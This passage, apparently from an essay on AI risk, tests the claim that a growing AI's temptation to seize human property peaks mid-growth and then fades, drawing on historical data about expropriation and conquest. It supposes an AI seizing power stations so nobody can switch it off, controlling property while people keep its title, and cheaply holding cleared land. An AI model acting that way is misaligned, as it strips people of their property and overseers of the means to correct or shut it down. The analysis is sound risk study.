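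The company in this example protects itself by putting little at risk at first and paying more later. Humans dealing with a growing AI would find both difficult. They can't keep most of the Earth out of its reach until it has earned their trust, and what they can offer is likely to lose value to the AI as it improves. Vernon's bargain is good support for the claim that temptation rises as leverage falls, but humans would find a self-enforcing contract of this kind harder to arrange than a mining company would.

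### The wave of the 1970s

Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, reports 598 expropriations in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. They became more frequent in the mid-1960s, peaked in the 1970s, and fell sharply between 1980 and 1985. Stephen Kobrin, who compiled the data for the first two decades, had already offered an explanation for the decline in his work on the years up to 1979. Minor (1994) extended the series to 1992 and found support for Kobrin's expectation that expropriation would keep declining.

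Kobrin counted "acts", each covering all the firms a government seized in one industry in one year. Sri Lanka's takeover of 233 tea estates counted as one act, and so did Chile's seizure of a giant copper company. The counts therefore measure how often governments seized foreign property, but not how much they took.

Tomz and Wright compiled a longer series, from 1929 to 2004. It also peaks in the 1970s, with smaller rises in the 1960s and at the end. They count forced sales and forced changes to contracts even when the government paid compensation, so their definition is broader than taking without payment.

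### Had the governments outgrown foreign property?

Tomz and Wright's model gives a way to test whether growth could explain the fall. Let $Y$ be a country's income before it pays a foreign company, $R$ the company's share of it, and $P$ the value to the government of staying on good terms with investors. With $U$ as the value the government puts on income, it seizes the company if

$$U(Y) > U(Y - R) + P$$

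If $U$ is a logarithm, this becomes

$$\frac{R}{Y} > 1 - e^{-P}$$

Tomz and Wright use the model to study booms and recessions, but it can also describe a growing country. Suppose $P$ is 0.05 and the company earns 10 a year. The government seizes the company if it earns more than 4.9% of national income, so seizure stops once national income reaches about 205. A country that starts with an income of 100 and grows by 5% a year reaches that level in under 15 years. This end to seizure is the falling part of the middle peak. A government with an insatiable goal would never reach an income at which it stopped seizing.

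Seizures probably fell too fast for rising national income to explain the drop. Five years of 5% growth would have reduced a company's share of national income by only about a fifth. The timing doesn't fit either. Tomz and Wright describe the 1980s as a period of severe hardship for developing countries, and many of them had stopped paying their debts. If governments had been losing interest in foreign property because they were getting richer, seizures should have picked up again when they got poorer.

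The size of the foreign stake does seem to have mattered. Kennedy compares Salvador Allende, the elected socialist president of Chile, with the leaders of Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil who also wanted state ownership of industry. Only Allende seized foreign property in every major sector. Kennedy attributes the difference to copper, a vital Chilean industry that foreign companies still dominated. In the other three countries, either foreigners had never controlled the main natural resources or an earlier government had taken them back. Foreign stakes in these countries' most important industries were small for those reasons, not because the domestic economy had outgrown them.

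### When little is left to take

According to Kennedy, one reason Kobrin gives for the decline is that governments had nationalized nearly all of the most sensitive industries, such as mining and oil, by 1976. This weakens the record as evidence that temptation faded, because seizures also fall when less is left to take. Suppose foreigners own 100 mines and a government seizes a fifth of the remaining ones each year. It takes 20 in the first year, 16 in the second and fewer than three in the tenth, although it is as eager to take each mine as before.

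A better measure would be seizures as a share of the foreign property that was left. Tomz and Wright adjust their counts for the number of countries where American investors held property, but a country with one foreign hotel counts as much as a country with a foreign oil industry. We therefore can't tell from the adjusted counts whether governments lost interest in seizing property or had little left to take.

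If seizures fell because foreigners had little property left to seize, they should return when foreigners acquire property again. Kennedy warned about this in 1992, when President Carlos Menem of Argentina was preparing to sell the state oil company, YPF. Kennedy thought it risky to let foreigners regain control of such a sensitive industry. The Spanish company Repsol later bought YPF, and in 2012 Argentina, by then richer than in 1992, expropriated 51% of it. One case proves little, but Kennedy made the prediction twenty years in advance, and the expropriation is the opposite of what we would expect if growth had ended the temptation.

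Some of the foreign property had also changed form. Tomz and Wright note that foreign money went increasingly into loans after the 1970s, and a wave of defaults followed in the 1980s. A government that refuses to repay a loan is also keeping a foreigner's property. Hardship explains many of the defaults better than greed does, so they aren't proof that governments were as willing to take foreign property as before. But counting only seized mines would miss the defaults and overstate how much safer foreigners' property had become in the 1980s.

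### Oil prices and regulation

*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that from 1960 to 2006, governments were more likely to nationalize in the oil industry when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. This fits the condition above, because a higher price raises a foreign oil company's share of the country's income. The temptation to seize can therefore rise and fall with the oil price several times while a country grows steadily.

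Commodity prices don't explain the whole wave of expropriations. Tomz and Wright point out that expropriations began to increase before prices soared. Expropriations were also falling by 1980, even though oil cost far more than in 1975. For an AI, a late rise in the value of human-held land would have much the same effect as an oil boom.

Kobrin also attributes the decline to governments becoming better at administration, which let them control foreign companies through regulation instead of owning them. UNCTAD's *Taking of Property* (2000), a guide to investment treaties from the UN's trade and development body, describes "indirect takings", in which the owner keeps the title but loses control of an asset or much of its value. It mentions that Britain and Canada renegotiated natural-resource contracts that had turned out badly for them. Tomz and Wright list Britain and Canada among the countries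 that never expropriated anyone, although a forced renegotiation can count as expropriation under their definition. Rich governments may seize less partly because they can get what they want through regulation or renegotiation.

In Thompson's model, a superintelligence can similarly prefer taxing people to robbing them. People might keep the title to a power station while the AI decided who received the electricity and how much to pay the owners. The number of open seizures would then fall while people were losing the use of their property.

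### Dependence on foreign money

Kobrin's remaining reasons are that memories of colonial rule had faded and that governments in debt needed foreign capital. This need gave foreign investors leverage, because a government that seized a factory risked losing future loans. Minor adds that many countries began to protect foreign investors by law and to sell off state-owned companies, which made a return to expropriation seem unlikely.

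Kennedy doubts that debt could restrain governments for long. He argues that they seized foreign property because they resented depending on foreigners, so more dependence could eventually provoke more seizures. As evidence, he points to the 28 governments, out of more than 300 he considered, that carried out 374 of the 598 expropriations. Nineteen came to power through violence, three of them at independence, and another seven through elections or peaceful independence movements. The leaders in both groups were committed nationalists, and in most of their countries foreign control dated from colonial rule.

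Iran is Kennedy's best case against the view that governments seized property only because they couldn't regulate it. The Shah's government was unusually good at regulating foreign companies, but the revolutionaries who overthrew him seized foreign property on a massive scale in 1979 and 1980. Kennedy says they wanted to get rid of the Shah's foreign allies and did not weigh the economic costs and benefits. Most mass expropriations had bad economic consequences, at least in the short term.

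I find Kennedy's account of the peak fairly convincing, and it makes the record less useful as evidence about a wish for resources. An AI that seized the power stations it depended on, so that nobody could threaten to switch them off, would be acting somewhat like these governments. Such seizures could cluster in the middle of the AI's growth even if its desire for wealth never changed.

### Reputation among investors

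Tomz and Wright found that, across the world, defaults on foreign loans were most common in the 1930s and 1980s, while expropriations were most common in the 1970s. This is almost the opposite of the pattern we would expect if robbing one group made everyone else distrust the robber. In that case, a government that planned to seize foreign factories should stop repaying foreign loans at the same time, since its reputation would be ruined either way.

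They suggest that stealing from one group may damage a country's relations with that group alone. In their simulations of this case, a country that raises money from both lenders and direct investors hardly ever steals, as long as good relations with each group are worth enough to it. It owes each group so little that stealing isn't worth the loss of that group's goodwill.

This is further evidence against Assadi's hope that AIs would leave human property alone so as not to alarm one another. Robbery seems to have hurt a government's reputation only narrowly, even among investors, who had good reason to pay attention. But Tomz and Wright also found that nearly 70% of countries committed either both kinds of theft or neither between 1929 and 2004. A pattern that strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Governments seem to differ in how trustworthy they are, and an AI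 that robbed humans might give other AIs useful information about its character, even if they didn't expect to be robbed next.

Seizures can also encourage more seizures. Kennedy thinks the 28 governments influenced others, which saw them get away with it. In a world with many AIs, the first successful seizure might do more to attract imitators than to frighten property owners.

### Conquest in the middle stage of development

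*Violent Adolescence* (Charles Boehmer and David Sobek, 2005) makes a similar case about countries and war. It argues that very poor countries lack the means to fight far from home, while rich ones have little use for more territory because most of their income comes from services. Countries in between have both the means and the motive. Its statistical analysis of states from 1870 to 1992 finds that conflict is most likely at intermediate levels of development.

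This is the closest historical parallel to the middle-peak claim, because it includes a reason for the rise and a reason for the fall. But involvement in a "militarized dispute" is a poor measure of seizure. Such a dispute can be a threat or a show of force over fishing rights or a border incident, and a country that is attacked also counts as involved. The curve is evidence that countries in the middle get into more disputes, but weaker evidence that they seize more land.

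It also isn't clear what the intermediate stage would be for an AI. Britain was one of the richest countries in the world while it was building the largest empire in history, so a country can be ahead of everyone else and still be in the dangerous stage. On this theory, Britain was still in that stage because of what its economy could do with the land. An AI might be far richer than humanity for a long time before more land stopped being useful to it.

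Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner (2011) extend the theory to empires in *The Political Economy of Imperialism, Decolonization and Development*. They argue that new technology makes expansion possible, but the advantage fades as military technology changes and labour becomes more expensive. Economic development also reduces what a conqueror gains from land, minerals and captured machinery.

An invented example illustrates the effect of expensive labour. A province yields 10,000 a year to whoever holds it, but the conqueror has to keep soldiers there, and each soldier costs as much as an ordinary worker earns at home.

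| Stage of the conqueror | Yearly wage | Soldiers needed | Yearly cost | Yearly gain from holding the province |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, with bad roads and old weapons | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | −10,000 |
| Middle, with railways and modern guns | 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Rich, with the same army | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | −10,000 |

The province is worth the same throughout. The rich country gives it up because 2,000 workers could earn twice as much at home as the province yields. Wages are a real example of a proportional cost, because they rise with the conqueror's wealth even if there is no risk of losing everything.

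Whether an AI would face such a cost depends on which of its robots' abilities improve as it grows. If a robot became ten times as productive in a factory but no better at guarding a hostile town, using it as a guard would mean losing ten times as much production. But if it became ten times as good at both, the AI would need a tenth as many guards and would lose no more production than before. In the table, a rich country that needed only 200 soldiers would spend 2,000 and gain 8,000, which is more than the middle country gained. Human armies haven't become nearly that much better at governing people who hate them. A superintelligence probably would improve that much, and it might not need to govern anyone if it wanted only the land.

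Gartzke and Rohner also argue that land and minerals matter less to a modern economy. A conqueror who seizes a city of programmers gets some offices and computers, but the programmers may leave or refuse to work. This protects rich countries from each other because their wealth is in people's skills. It would do little to protect humans from an AI that had no use for their skills and wanted space and energy, since a conqueror can take both.

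### Other reasons for fewer conquests

Nuclear weapons are a rival explanation for the fall in conquest. They make attacking a country that has them extremely dangerous, however valuable its land is. They could not have caused a fall in conquest between countries without them, unless a nuclear-armed ally offered protection. Against an AI, they would matter most while its data centres were on Earth and it couldn't stop a missile. They would probably be a weak deterrent to an AI with factories throughout the solar system, which is when, according to the middle-peak claim, its interest in seizing human property would fade.

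Norms may have done more for small countries. The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against each other's territory, and other governments have often refused to recognize conquests. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an international coalition drove it out within seven months. Kuwait did little to rescue itself and survived because stronger states cared about the precedent or the oil. An AI would face a similar deterrent only if other AIs were willing to fight over what it did to people.

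Trade is the explanation closest to a repeated game. A country that can buy oil from its neighbour every year gains less by invading than one that can't, and an invasion may cut off its trade with everyone else. Trade discourages invasion as long as the neighbour has something to sell or the other trading partners object.

All these explanations predict fewer conquests in the same period, so we can't work out from the dates alone how much growth contributed. Countries became richer at about the time they acquired nuclear weapons, joined the UN and began to trade more. The theory that rich countries lose interest in land would be easier to test if we could find a rich country that had plenty of land, could take more without serious risk, and still chose not to. But a country surrounded by weak neighbours usually has allies, customers or critics who would object if it seized land.

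Russia's recent wars are evidence against the simplest version of the theory. Russia had more land than any other country when it annexed Crimea in 2014, which enlarged its territory by less than 0.2%. In 2022 it began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, whose area is about 3.5% of Russia's. If the decision to attack depended on how much land a country could gain relative to what it already had, Russia should have been the least likely to fight for more.

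Russia probably didn't invade Ukraine because it was short of land. Its leaders spoke of history, national identity and the threat from NATO, and Crimea has an important naval base. These motives could make a stronger party seize something small and expensive long after it has stopped wanting more resources.

### Outgrowing the prize

Of the two records, conquest is better evidence that wealth itself can end a temptation. Conquest plausibly becomes less attractive as the conqueror grows richer, even when the victim is weak, because the conqueror gives up more by sending workers to hold a province. It is hard to say how much of the fall in conquest this explains. The decline in expropriation looks more like a change in opportunities. Governments had already taken the most tempting industries, they had learned to control the rest without owning them, and many needed loans.

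An AI could have the first two of these reasons to stop seizing things, but by then people would already have lost their property or control of it. It would have the third reason only while it needed something from them. Even the mechanism from conquest protects people only if taking their land continues to use up resources that the AI could use better elsewhere. If a handful of machines could clear a continent, doing so would still be worthwhile however rich the AI became.
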